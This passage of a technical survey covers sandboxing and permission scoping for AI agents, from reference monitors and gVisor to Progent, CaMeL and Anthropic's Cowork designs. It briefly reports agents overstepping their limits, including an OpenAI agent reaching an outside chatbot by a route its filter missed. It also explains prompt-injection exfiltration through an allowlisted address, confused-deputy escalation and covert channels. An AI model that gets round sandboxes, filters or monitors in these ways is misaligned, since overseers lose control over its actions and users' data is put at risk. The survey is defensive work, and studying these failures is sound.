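Many accounts of these deaths point to what the victim did wrong. Sanderson and colleagues concluded that the major factor in the 1984 death may have been the operator's behaviour. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, attributed most robot accidents to human error and called for greater awareness among workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. In another opinion in the Holbrook case, from 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan noted that the victim's employer had stopped paying workers' compensation on the grounds that she was acting outside the scope of her employment. The employer later settled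 for $125,000.

Some victims broke rules they had learned, but that explains little about why the rules were their only protection. After three of the deaths, the equipment was changed: the die-casting company replaced its rail with a fence that closed the gaps, Kawasaki put up higher fences, and Holbrook's line got a new program. Each change would have made the fatal step harder or less dangerous, whatever the worker's reason for taking it.

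Machine faults also played a larger part in early robot accidents than the emphasis on human error suggests. Kawaguchi and colleagues report a survey of 18 near misses, about half of them due to robot faults and the rest to human actions. No comparable breakdown exists for the 41 deaths in Layne's study, because the short descriptions rarely show whether a worker skipped a step, a device failed, or the designers had left a gap in the safeguards.

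## What does a software sandbox enforce, and what does it leave open?

The interlocked gate at the Michigan die-casting plant worked, but the operator got in without opening it. A software check on access to a file likewise fails if a program can reach the file another way. More than fifty years ago, computer scientists worked out what such a check needs.

### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machine, so they did little against a malicious user who was allowed to log in. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use a file, device or program with a list of what the user or program is allowed to do. It has to meet three requirements:

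- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access has to go through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The list can be a grid, with programs in the rows and resources in the columns. For an agent fixing a bug, the entry might be "read and write" under the project folder and blank under the payroll files.

Anderson showed how a Honeywell computer of the time fell short. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own part of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and the operating system mostly ran with this check suspended. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely.

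Testing a system by attacking it cannot replace that analysis. Every known team that had tried to break into such systems had succeeded, and Anderson pointed out that a failed attempt would still have left the system's security unknown.

Many current agents don't meet these requirements either. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four agents that people run on their own computers, including the popular OpenClaw. In all four, the code that controls file access has the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so the file access controls aren't well protected against tampering. One of the four, IronClaw, sandboxes the tools it calls directly but not those it reaches through a separate tool server, so some actions bypass the check.

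*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) comes closer to Anderson's design. Its monitor runs on hardware that shields it from the rest of the machine, and it blocks any tool call that doesn't match a policy written for the task. The reported overhead is less than 1%. But the monitor uses a language model to judge whether a call complies with privacy law, and nobody can analyse a language model completely.

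### One command and the kernel

Suppose an agent makes a tool call to run a project's tests. The tests use a package from the internet, and a script in that package tries to read a private key in the user's home folder, delete files in another project, and send data to an unknown server.

Checking the tool call wouldn't reveal any of this, because "run the tests" is a reasonable request. But to access a file or a network, the script has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most sandboxes therefore work at or below the level of system calls.

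### Process restrictions

The lightest kind of sandbox gives the kernel extra rules for one program and everything that program starts. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a version for Linux. Before a command runs, Sandlock gives the kernel rules for which folders the command may read and write. A separate supervisor program makes the decisions that depend on details known only later, such as which server a program is trying to contact. With suitable rules, Sandlock would block all three of the script's actions.

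Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on ten actions, some permitted and some forbidden, and it handled all ten correctly. This shows that the rules work as written, but not that they would withstand an attacker. Sandlock relies on the kernel to enforce its rules, so a flaw in the kernel could defeat it. Wang and Zheng recommend a virtual machine when one computer runs hostile programs from different customers.

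A sandbox's default rules matter as much as its mechanism. By default, the local sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets commands read almost any file on the computer but write only in the working folder. So the script could probably read the private key, but it couldn't delete the other project or contact an unapproved server.

This sandbox also covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in file tools and any connected tool servers run directly on the user's computer. A separate package puts the whole agent behind the same kind of boundary. If its settings file is missing, the package starts anyway with built-in rules, so the documentation warns that starting without an error doesn't prove the user's settings loaded. A user can check by trying something the settings forbid, much as a maintenance worker presses the start button after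 locking out a machine to confirm that it stays off.

### Containers

A container gives a program its own view of the computer, with separate files, processes and network connections. In the example, the script couldn't find the private key or the other project unless someone had put them in the container. A container is safer than a list of forbidden folders, which protects only what its author remembered to include.

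All containers on a machine share its kernel. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) notes that a kernel bug that affects one container therefore affects all of them. Ghosh's system runs each job in a virtual machine instead of a container.

Wang and Zheng found that a trivial command took about 44 times as long in Docker, the best-known container software, as in Sandlock. Docker probably spends much of that time on its own setup. In *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), runc, the low-level program that creates the container, took 44 ms by itself and 61 ms on a busy processor.

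### A substitute kernel

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the real one. This substitute runs as an ordinary program with few privileges. It handles the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker who finds a bug in it gains control of a restricted program, and still has to break out of that program to reach the rest of the machine.

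How much a sandbox slows a program depends on what the program does. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, calculations and memory access run at full speed, because the processor executes them directly. System calls, network traffic and file operations take longer. A program that does little work between system calls, such as a fast database, can slow down a lot.

The delay a sandbox adds is easier to accept for an agent, which spends much of its time waiting for its model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20–40% slower. The model took 500 to 3,000 ms to respond, so the delay per connection was at most 1% of the response time. A gVisor report (2021) says that at the Chinese company Ant, after engineers had worked on the bottlenecks, 70% of applications had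 less than 1% overhead and another 25% had less than 3%.

Compatibility can be a bigger problem than speed. The substitute has to imitate a real kernel, and Wang and Zheng warn that some software-building tools depend on kernel details it may not reproduce.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, running on simulated hardware. If the script took over that kernel, it would still be inside the virtual machine. To get out, it would have to find a flaw in the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machine) or in anything else on the host that exchanges data with the virtual machine.

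Firecracker, a hypervisor that Amazon uses for its cloud services, simulates only a few devices to keep this boundary small. Ghosh's system also leaves out the network card. Commands, connections and finished work all pass through a few channels that software on the host controls. There is no other exit, so the system comes close to meeting Anderson's second requirement. But its first version doesn't yet use Firecracker's own extra layer of confinement, and Ghosh trusts the host completely.

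In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) considers containers weaker than small virtual machines, but says the comparison is less clear for process restrictions because it depends on the expected attack. A carefully written set of restrictions may block more of what matters than a virtual machine containing the user's whole home folder.

Virtual machines also use memory less flexibly. *ParaCell* (2026) measured Claude Code's memory use once a second during programming tasks and found sharp, irregular peaks. Virtual machines usually manage memory in large blocks. This can make memory-intensive programs about 12% faster, but it makes it hard to return small amounts of unused memory between peaks. An operator who runs hundreds of agents on one server must therefore choose between wasted memory and slower programs.

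### The outbound filter

A virtual machine protects the computer it runs on, but if the network connection is open, a script running in it could still send out everything the virtual machine contains. Prasakis therefore distinguishes a sandbox's boundary with the host from its boundary with the internet. An OpenAI agent crossed the internet boundary before it broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

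The usual control at the second boundary is an outbound allowlist, which names the only network destinations a sandboxed program may contact. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, checks each requested destination against the list. In Ghosh's system, the proxy also refuses internal addresses, even if they are on the list. A request for an unlisted destination can wait up to two minutes for a person to approve it.

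A sandbox's filter has to cover every route out. According to Ghosh, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent had reached an outside chatbot by a route its sandbox's filter didn't cover.

Even a complete filter controls only which servers the agent contacts, not what it sends. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can normally read the server's name but not the request. Sandlock can restrict requests to particular pages and actions on a server, but the user has to let it decrypt any encrypted traffic. The user then has to trust the filter with everything the agent sends and receives, including passwords.

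### What the layers cost together

The start-up times in the table come from Wang and Zheng, who measured Sandlock and Docker themselves. The figures for gVisor and Firecracker are rougher.

| Layer | What it blocks | What it trusts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions (Sandlock) | System calls that break the rules | The host's kernel and whoever wrote the rules | About 6 ms to start |
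| Container (Docker) | Access to files and processes outside the container | The host's kernel | About 300 ms to start |
| Substitute kernel (gVisor) | Most direct contact with the host's kernel | The substitute and the few calls it makes | About 200 ms to start |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | Direct use of the host's kernel | The hypervisor and the hardware | About 100 ms to start |
| Outbound filter (in Sandlock) | Connections to unlisted destinations | The proxy and every listed destination | About 0.035 ms per exchange |

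Stronger isolation doesn't always take longer to start. Firecracker is faster here than Docker, although it gives the program a kernel of its own.

How often the sandbox starts makes more difference. If an agent runs 30 commands a minute, each in a new Docker container, starting the containers takes 9 seconds of every minute. With Sandlock it would take about 0.2 seconds. The agent could also start one virtual machine for the whole job, which takes 0.1 seconds, but then a harmful script in the third command could affect the twentieth.

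Not all virtual machines start this quickly. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that ordinary cloud virtual machines, the slowest platform in its comparison, took more than a hundred times longer to start than the fastest. For the heaviest workload, cloud virtual machines took only about 1.9 times as long as the fastest platform.

The time people spend setting up and using a sandbox may matter more than the milliseconds it adds when software runs. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 coding-agent users ran their agents in a sandbox. Obstacles included setting up the environment and sharing files. Prasakis recruited people through professional contacts and university groups, so the figure is only a rough indication.

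### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it confines agents in three of its products. The designs differ mainly in where the agent runs and how much the user can be expected to understand.

| | Temporary container | Sandbox on the user's machine | Local virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | claude.ai, when it runs code | Claude Code, for programmers | Claude Cowork, for general office work |
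| Main barrier | gVisor on Anthropic's servers | Process restrictions | A hypervisor |
| What the agent can still damage | Files in the temporary container | The local workspace | The folder the user selects |
| What the user must understand | Nothing about the commands | Shell commands | Nothing about the commands |

The temporary container is the easiest to make safe because it has no access to the user's computer and its files last only for one session. Anthropic's main concern with this design was protecting its own servers and keeping customers' data separate. But the agent can't work on files where the user keeps them.

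Claude Code needs those files, and its users can usually read the commands it proposes. Its sandbox blocks network access by default and allows writing only in the workspace, so users see fewer approval prompts. But a program outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce these restrictions, and a tired user or a persuasive prompt injection can lead that program to run a command unrestricted.

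The first version of Cowork had no such program. The whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant it an exception. This was the most complete confinement of the three, but the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the part that runs the model's loop of steps outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because some of them had to work with programs on the user's computer.

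Anthropic says that moving the loop had little effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code the agent runs. That is plausible for the code, but the tool servers now have whatever access the user's computer gives them, and Anthropic lets administrators decide which servers to allow.

Six main mechanisms isolate Cowork's virtual machine. Two work from outside it and would still work if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine's kernel. The other four depend on that kernel. This division is sensible, but the six mechanisms are not independent barriers. One kernel failure could disable four of them at once, just as one power failure could disable two gate switches that share a supply.

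### Everything inside the shared folder

An agent that can write to a folder can still wreck it or quietly introduce a mistake, however strong the sandbox is.

The damage can also spread later. If the agent changes a program in the shared folder and the user runs that program the next day, it runs outside the sandbox with all the user's privileges. Anthropic's documentation advises that after an unattended session, people review the folders they left writable.

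Giving an agent narrower access helps. Cowork can open a folder as read-only, or let the agent read and write files but not delete them. The second option protects against deletion, but may not stop the agent from overwriting a file with nonsense.

A sandbox can also hold back an agent's changes until someone accepts them. Sandlock can store everything a command writes in a separate layer, which the user can inspect and then keep or discard. Ghosh's system returns the work as a list of changes and decides on each file separately. With both systems, mistakes can be undone before the changes are accepted, but neither system identifies the mistakes, so a user who accepts 200 changed files without reading them gets little protection.

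### An approved destination

Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service to work, so the sandbox's allowlist included that service's address. An outside researcher reported that an attacker could use this connection to send a user's files from the sandbox to an account the attacker controlled. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". The filter checked the destination, found it on the allowlist, and let the files through.

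People had trusted the address because it belonged to Anthropic. But anyone can have an account there, and the service can store files as well as run the model. The filter identified the address correctly but didn't check whose account the files went to, which the user's safety depended on.

Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as granting capabilities than as filtering destinations. Each entry permits every function the agent can reach at that address. A list of only ten services with 50 functions each grants 500 permissions, most of which nobody has considered. A service can also add functions after someone has approved it.

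The company added a second proxy, which forwards a request to its service only if the request carries the identity of that Cowork session. This proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. A check is harder to protect from tampering when it runs beside the program it restrains, so the fix closes one gap but makes Anderson's first requirement harder to meet.

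Other approved services can have similar gaps. Ghosh warns that some fetch material from elsewhere on request and can pass data to places that aren't on the allowlist. Wang and Zheng likewise consider a list of addresses necessary but insufficient. The safest service to allow is one that can do only one thing, but few popular services are that limited.

Anthropic found that widely used components such as gVisor and the hypervisors held across its products, while the proxy it had written itself failed, and it takes this as a reason to be wary of custom parts. That is reasonable, but the evidence comes from one company, and the proxy's task was also harder. A hypervisor has to block everything except a few fixed exchanges, while the proxy had to allow useful traffic and block harmful traffic to the same address.

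Some data leaves the sandbox by design. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user's prompts and the files Claude reads go to Anthropic or another model provider with or without a sandbox. Someone who can't let a file leave the building has to keep it away from the agent or run the model locally.

### Hidden channels

Even a program with no network connection can sometimes send information. Lampson's 1973 paper sorts the possible leaks into three groups:

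- Storage: the program leaves data somewhere that another program can read later.
- Legitimate channels: it hides data in something it is supposed to send.
- Covert channels: it uses an effect that nobody intended as communication, such as how busy it keeps the computer.

His example of a legitimate channel is the bill for a service. The program's owner has to receive the bill, and the program could encode a message in the amount. A bill of less than $100, stated to the cent, has 10,000 possible values, so it can carry about 13 bits. A 256-bit secret key would take 20 such bills, or 78 if the system allowed only ten different prices.

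Limiting a channel's capacity in this way is the less demanding of Lampson's remedies. The stricter one lets the customer set everything that goes into the channel in advance. This includes the bill, which the service can then only accept or refuse. For covert channels, the operating system might have to slow the program down or create unnecessary disk activity to make the program's behaviour match what the customer specified.

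Steven Lipner, a member of Anderson's panel, replied to Lampson in 1975. According to slides from Purdue University, he thought systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. Modern designers often accept that covert channels stay open. Wang and Zheng, for example, leave them out of Sandlock's scope.

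This is a sensible priority for most agents. An agent that can send emails or publish code can already send whole files through legitimate channels, so an attacker doesn't need to signal through the processor's workload. Covert channels matter more when every other channel out of the sandbox is closed and the sandbox holds something small and valuable, such as a key.

One of Lampson's basic rules is that a confined program must keep no memory from one use to the next, because otherwise it could collect one customer's data and hand it over later. A temporary container that starts empty each time satisfies this rule. But many agents now keep notes between sessions to be more useful, and an agent that carries notes from one client's project to another's breaks the rule, however well its virtual machine isolates it.

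### Walls that block the view

Companies often install monitoring software on employees' computers to detect signs of an attack. When Anthropic offered Cowork to large companies, their security teams asked why this software couldn't show what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that confined the agent also hid its activity from the software, which could detect only a single opaque process on the host.

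Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve records of the agent's activity afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. The company advises other developers to plan for this problem early.

Monitoring at the boundary avoids part of the problem. In Ghosh's system, a separate program that the agent can't reach decides whether to allow each connection and file change before it leaves the virtual machine. The program signs a record of each decision, so anyone can later check that the record is unaltered. The record doesn't cover what happens inside the virtual machine, and an intact record of an approved connection doesn't show whether the data sent was harmless.

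## How narrowly can an agent's permissions be drawn?

A sandbox can allow or block an agent's connection to a shop's payment service. Once the connection is open, the payment service allows or refuses each request based on the agent's credential. Permission scoping means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, and only while the task needs it.

The underlying principle, least privilege, goes back to a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes their definition, which says that a program should use "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Like a sandbox, this is meant to limit the damage when the program goes wrong.

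### One refund, two credentials

In an invented example, a support worker at an online shop asks an agent to refund a customer $40 for order 5012, a kettle that arrived broken. The shop could still refund 20,000 orders from the past year, worth an average of $60 each. The agent could use the shop's general account key or a token made for this refund.

| | General account key | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|
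| Records | All 20,000 orders | Order 5012 |
| Actions | Refund, edit, delete | Refund |
| Amount | Up to $1.2 million | $40 in total |
| Time | Until someone withdraws it | 10 minutes |

The agent can complete the refund with either the general key or the token. If a prompt injection in the customer's email steers the agent, the general key puts $1.2 million at risk, while the token risks only $40, which the shop probably owes the customer anyway. The $40 limit has to apply to the total refunded, because a limit on each refund would let the agent pay the customer repeatedly.

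The token doesn't improve the agent's judgement. The agent can still pay the $40 before anyone has checked that the kettle was broken.

### The confused deputy

With the general key, access depends on the agent's identity. The payment service identifies the shop's agent and looks up what it may do, which includes refunding any order. The narrow token is what computer scientists call a capability. It carries the permission with the request, and the service checks that the order in the request matches the one in the token.

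The difference matters most when a program acts for someone who has fewer rights than the program does. In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

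A user entered the name of the billing file as the compiler's output file. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem. If users had to hand over a token for the output file instead of typing its name, this user would have had no token for the billing file.

An agent with the general key is a deputy of this kind. If the customer's email contains the number of somebody else's order, the agent has the right to refund that order even though the customer doesn't. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem between agents, where one that can't use a tool asks a more trusted agent to use it. *SudoBench* (2026) includes confused-deputy cases in its tests of how agents handle authorisation.

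*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compared broad access tokens with narrow ones limited to a task, using five open models. Under attack, the models still chose actions outside their task, but none of the harmful ones succeeded with narrow tokens. Tying the token to its sender, or moving the decision to a separate policy service, brought no further benefit, presumably because the attacks steered the agent instead of stealing its token. The absence of successful harmful actions is close to inevitable, since a service that refuses everything outside a token's scope can't carry out an out-of-scope request. The result shows that narrow tokens work once someone has chosen the right scope, which is the harder problem.

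### Rules for each tool call

Many services offer only broad keys, but a developer can put a checker between the agent and its tools. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against a list of rules, each of which names a tool and sets conditions on the values the agent fills in. For the kettle, the rules might allow the agent to read order 5012, and to make a refund if the order is 5012 and the amount is at most $40. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule and returns the reason, so the agent can try something else. The check doesn't use a language model, so a persuasive email can't influence it.

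Progent checks each call separately, so the refund rule has to disappear after the first payment, or the agent could pay twice.

A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an outsider could have written. It then proposes changes as the agent learns more. Suppose the order record shows that the customer also paid $6 for delivery, and the model proposes raising the limit to $46. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old policy *P* with the new policy *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the change is a narrowing when

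*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Changes that narrow the agent's permissions take effect automatically. The $46 limit would allow a refund that the old policy blocked, so it expands the permissions and needs approval. Unless someone approves an expansion, the agent's permissions can only shrink, even if an attacker has fooled the model that writes the rules.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, limits how much an email can influence the agent's plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain how it works in *CaMeLoT* (2026). Suppose the support worker doesn't give an order number and just writes, "Refund the order this customer is complaining about."

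1. A privileged model reads only this request and writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the order number, look up the order, refund it.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the order number.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It tags the order number with its source, the email, and with who may see it.
4. Before the refund, a policy examines the call and the tags, and allows or denies it.

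If the email contains an instruction to delete the customer's account, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the model that wrote it never sees the email. But the email can still supply the wrong order number. Protection against that depends on the policy in step 4. A strict policy would refuse any order number that came from an email, which would also block the refund the worker wanted. A better policy would check that the order belongs to the person who sent the email, but whoever writes the policy has to think of that check. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox does not check where data came from.

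CaMeL checks a call against its policies only when the program reaches that call. If the shop requires a supervisor's approval for refunds and the program has no step for getting it, the agent does all the preparation and then fails at the refund. CaMeLoT adds a check before the program runs. It maps every path the program could take and looks for one that breaks a rule, such as "no refund without approval". If it finds one, the privileged model can use that path to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe program.

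### Labels and forbidden flows

Mandatory access control imposes rules that ordinary users and programs can't relax. SEAgent, a system built by Ji and colleagues, applies this idea to AI agents. It labels every tool, database and agent to show, for example, whether its content is trustworthy and how sensitive its actions are. During a task, SEAgent tracks where information flows and blocks a tool call if the information's route to that call matches a forbidden pattern.

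One pattern runs from a source of unfiltered outside content to a tool that makes a sensitive change. Another runs from an untrusted agent to a sensitive tool, even if a trusted agent sits in between, so it covers the confused deputy. Such rules can be applied without knowledge of the task, but they are coarse. A customer's email is unfiltered outside content and a refund is a sensitive change, so SEAgent's standard rule would probably block the kettle refund whenever the agent had read the email first.

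SEAgent allows a call that matches no pattern, whereas Progent blocks a call that matches no rule. A forgotten rule can therefore let a harmful call through in SEAgent, while in Progent it can block a call the agent needs.

### Approval for one exact request

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) keeps the payment key away from the agent, which can only propose a refund. A trusted program adds the details the agent shouldn't control, such as who is asking, and uses a secret key to compute a code from the complete request. If the policy permits the request, the approval applies only to that code. A separate executor, the only component that can contact the payment service, recomputes the code before paying. If anyone has changed the order number since the approval, the codes don't match and the executor refuses. It also refuses approvals that have expired or already been used.

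This prevents an approved refund from turning into a different one. It doesn't help if the policy approves the wrong refund, which Ma and Schmid count among the remaining failures.

### Permissions that end with the step

An agent often needs a file or service for a few minutes but keeps access for the whole task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a system that withdraws a coding agent's access as soon as the reason for it has passed.

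Each task has a written contract that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, and which events end each temporary permission. When the agent requests a listed file, Portico issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file and action. Once the tests for that step pass, Portico removes the handle and rejects any later attempt to use it. The event that ends a permission has to come from a trusted source, such as a test that Portico ran. The agent can't extend or end a permission by writing that it has finished.

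The kettle token could likewise end when the payment service confirms the refund, instead of staying valid for the rest of its 10 minutes. If the bank rejected the payment an hour later, the agent would need a new token, and the bank's notice could be the trusted event that permits one.

### How much protection, at what cost?

Most of these systems have results on AgentDojo, which has 97 everyday tasks, such as paying bills and managing email, and hundreds of attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. Each arrow in the table points from the agent's result without the safeguard to its result with it.

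| System | Test | Tested by | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | Shi and colleagues | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent | Agent Security Bench | Shi and colleagues | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| SecureClaw | AgentDojo | Ma and Schmid | 31.5% → 0.6% | 70.1% → 60.8% |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo for attacks, API-Bank for tasks | Ji and colleagues | 39.1% → 0% | 73.0% → 68.3% |
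| Portico | Coding tasks | Santos-Grueiro | Late reuse: 10 of 10 → 0 of 10 | 97% → 87% |

The rows can't be compared directly, because the tests used different models and partly different tasks. On AgentDojo, for example, Progent's agent ran on GPT-4o and SecureClaw's on the smaller GPT-4o mini. Each system's developers also ran its tests themselves.

In the tests by Shi and colleagues, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The results therefore provide little evidence about the value of the solver's check. They mainly show that the model wrote good rules, and its initial rules alone cut the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

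Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that CaMeL can also reduce successful attacks on AgentDojo to nearly zero while keeping the agent highly useful. The extra computation can be moderate. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88× for agents that operate a screen, though misleading screen content could still corrupt the data they worked with.

SEAgent's figures are harder to interpret because Ji and colleagues measured attacks and completed work on different tests. A rule that blocks most sensitive changes after an agent encounters outside content will stop most attacks, and it hinders only tasks that need both outside content and sensitive changes. On API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use, correctness on two-tool tasks fell from 74% to 50%.

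Portico's zero out of ten follows almost directly from its design. A more informative result is that the comparison agent, which got the same permissions at the same moments but never lost them, completed no more of those ten runs than Portico did. The 10-point loss in the table comes from a broader set of coding tasks, where the alternative was a fixed list of permissions or none at all. Agents that could use only their initial permissions completed 21% of those tasks, so being able to request more made a large difference. In another set of runs, Portico completed 31 of 42 tasks, while the version without withdrawal completed all 42. Some permissions had ended too early, and the agent either had no way to get them back or didn't ask.

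*INFUSE* (2026) found much worse results when it adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to shell commands. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut completed tasks by 64–75% on three of four models. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. But the result is plausible, because a rule can check a refund tool's order number and amount, while a shell accepts almost any text and one command can do many things.

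### Deciding in advance what a task needs

When the support worker asks for the refund, nobody may know yet that the customer also paid for delivery, or used a gift card for half the price. A token that allowed only a $40 refund to one card would then be too narrow, so the agent would fail and someone would complain. If the token were too broad, the refund would go through and nobody would notice the excess permission. Complaints therefore tend to push permissions wider over time.

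AgentDojo misses much of this difficulty. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after learning something new. A safeguard can score well on the rest by holding the agent to its first plan. Their own test has 60 tasks, all of which require replanning. These tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and give the agent more tools to choose from. Each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a prompt on a checkout page to log in first.

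Of ten safeguards tested, almost all either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. CaMeL lost many tasks because it depends on its initial plan. Progent lost many because accurate rules are harder to write when there are more tools. Better models may write better plans and rules, but the small task losses on AgentDojo are a poor guide to open-ended work.

The same action can be necessary in one task and excessive in another. Wu and colleagues studied skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code that people download for their agents. One skill was supposed to track work sessions and draw a chart, but it also sent a report to an outside recipient on the messaging service Telegram. Sending the report was excessive for a user who only wanted the chart, but it might have been necessary for a user who had asked to share it.

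To decide whether an action is excessive, Wu and colleagues check whether the user's request authorises it, and run the task again without the action. If the task still succeeds, the action was unnecessary. By this standard, 6,590 of 68,312 published skills, or almost one in ten, had more access than some of their tasks needed. Making the excessive actions conditional on the request removed 88.56% of them, and all the tested tasks still worked.

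This method suits repetitive work. A shop that has processed thousands of refunds can find out which permissions they used and how often delivery costs came up. It can't do that for a task nobody has tried before, and many people use agents for such tasks.

### Who should write the policy?

Hand-written policies were the most secure in Progent's tests, and they reduced successful attacks to zero on Agent Security Bench. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that writing policies by hand is error-prone. It is also slow, because each task needs its own policy.

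Reviewing only the expansions takes less time, since they made up 6% of policy changes in the AgentDojo runs. If an agent handled 200 refunds a day with five changes each, a person would have to review 60 expansions, or one every eight minutes in an eight-hour shift. That is manageable, but some requests are hard to judge. Shi and colleagues found that most attacks that got past the model's rules used tools that closely resembled legitimate ones, and they doubted that a person could have told the two apart without knowing which tools to trust.

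Fixed rules such as SEAgent's need little attention once written, and anyone can inspect them. Their weak point is the labels. SEAgent wrongly blocked two ordinary tasks because they used Wikipedia, which was labelled as unfiltered content. Relabelling Wikipedia as trusted would have let both tasks through, but it would also have meant trusting pages that anyone can edit.

Models write policies quickly, but often get them wrong. *Reparo* (2026) had models write access policies and repair any that a validator rejected, after which 99–100% were valid. Validity only means that the software accepts the policy's form. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) checked the meaning of policies that a model wrote in one attempt. The model got 62.5% of the prohibitions wrong and left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that needed one. For the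 shop, "agents may refund orders from their own customers" could become a rule that lets them refund anyone's order.

Models can get better at drawing permissions narrowly. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained a model to give its helper agents narrower access. In a case study on land boundaries, three helpers analysed satellite images, survey data and legal texts, each with only the tools and files for its part, and the task still succeeded. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that models check permissions better when someone spells out what the agent may do.

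For now, the most sensible arrangement is for a model to draft the rules for each task, an exact check to catch every expansion of the agent's permissions, and a person to approve the expansions that matter. People should also write a few permanent prohibitions that no task can override, as Progent allows. The shop could, for example, bar its agent from ever changing a customer's bank details.

Reviewing each agent's permissions separately can miss dangers that arise when they are combined. Suppose one agent may correct order totals, and another may refund up to the total of an order. Each permission looks reasonable, but together they allow a refund of any size. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes mapping which agents can influence one another through shared files or messages, and reviewing their combined permissions. The idea is sound, but so far it is supported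 only by theory and an illustrative example, not by an experiment.

### Withdrawing a credential and cutting off power

Withdrawing an agent's credential is like opening a machine's disconnect switch, because both work from outside and don't depend on the agent or machine to cooperate. The steps of lockout also show what withdrawing a credential alone can miss.

Before servicing a machine, a maintenance worker finds every energy source, because cutting the electricity may leave the compressed air on. Cutting off an agent's access likewise requires finding every credential it holds. The refund agent may have a payment key, a mailbox login and another key that it saved in a file last week. Withdrawing only the payment key would leave the other two in place.

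Withdrawing the key may not stop a refund that the payment service has already accepted and queued, just as switching off a machine may not release the energy stored in it. Santos-Grueiro similarly argues that systems handling several calls at once must check the permission again immediately before each call takes effect, because otherwise withdrawal stops only new approvals. Some services also check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they keep accepting a withdrawn token until it expires, which takes at most 10 minutes for the kettle token. A short lifetime is therefore useful even when someone can withdraw the token at any moment.

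Opening a switch stops the current, but deleting a key from an agent's sandbox leaves every copy of the key valid. The service that accepts the key therefore has to revoke it. Tying a token to its sender also makes a stolen copy harder to use.

Someone can check that a credential has been withdrawn by using it for a harmless request, such as reading an order, and confirming that the service refuses. This test can mislead, because the request might fail for another reason, such as a network fault, just as a robot might not start with its gate open for a reason unrelated to the gate. Making the same request successfully just before the withdrawal rules out some of these other reasons.

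The biggest difference is who controls the restart. A worker inside a robot cell keeps the only key to a personal padlock. When a shop withdraws an agent's credential to investigate a wrong refund, an administrator or an automatic process can often issue a new one before the investigation ends. A service that issued no new credential until every investigator had agreed would be closer to the padlock. Portico provides part of this protection, since an agent can't reopen a closed permission just by asking.

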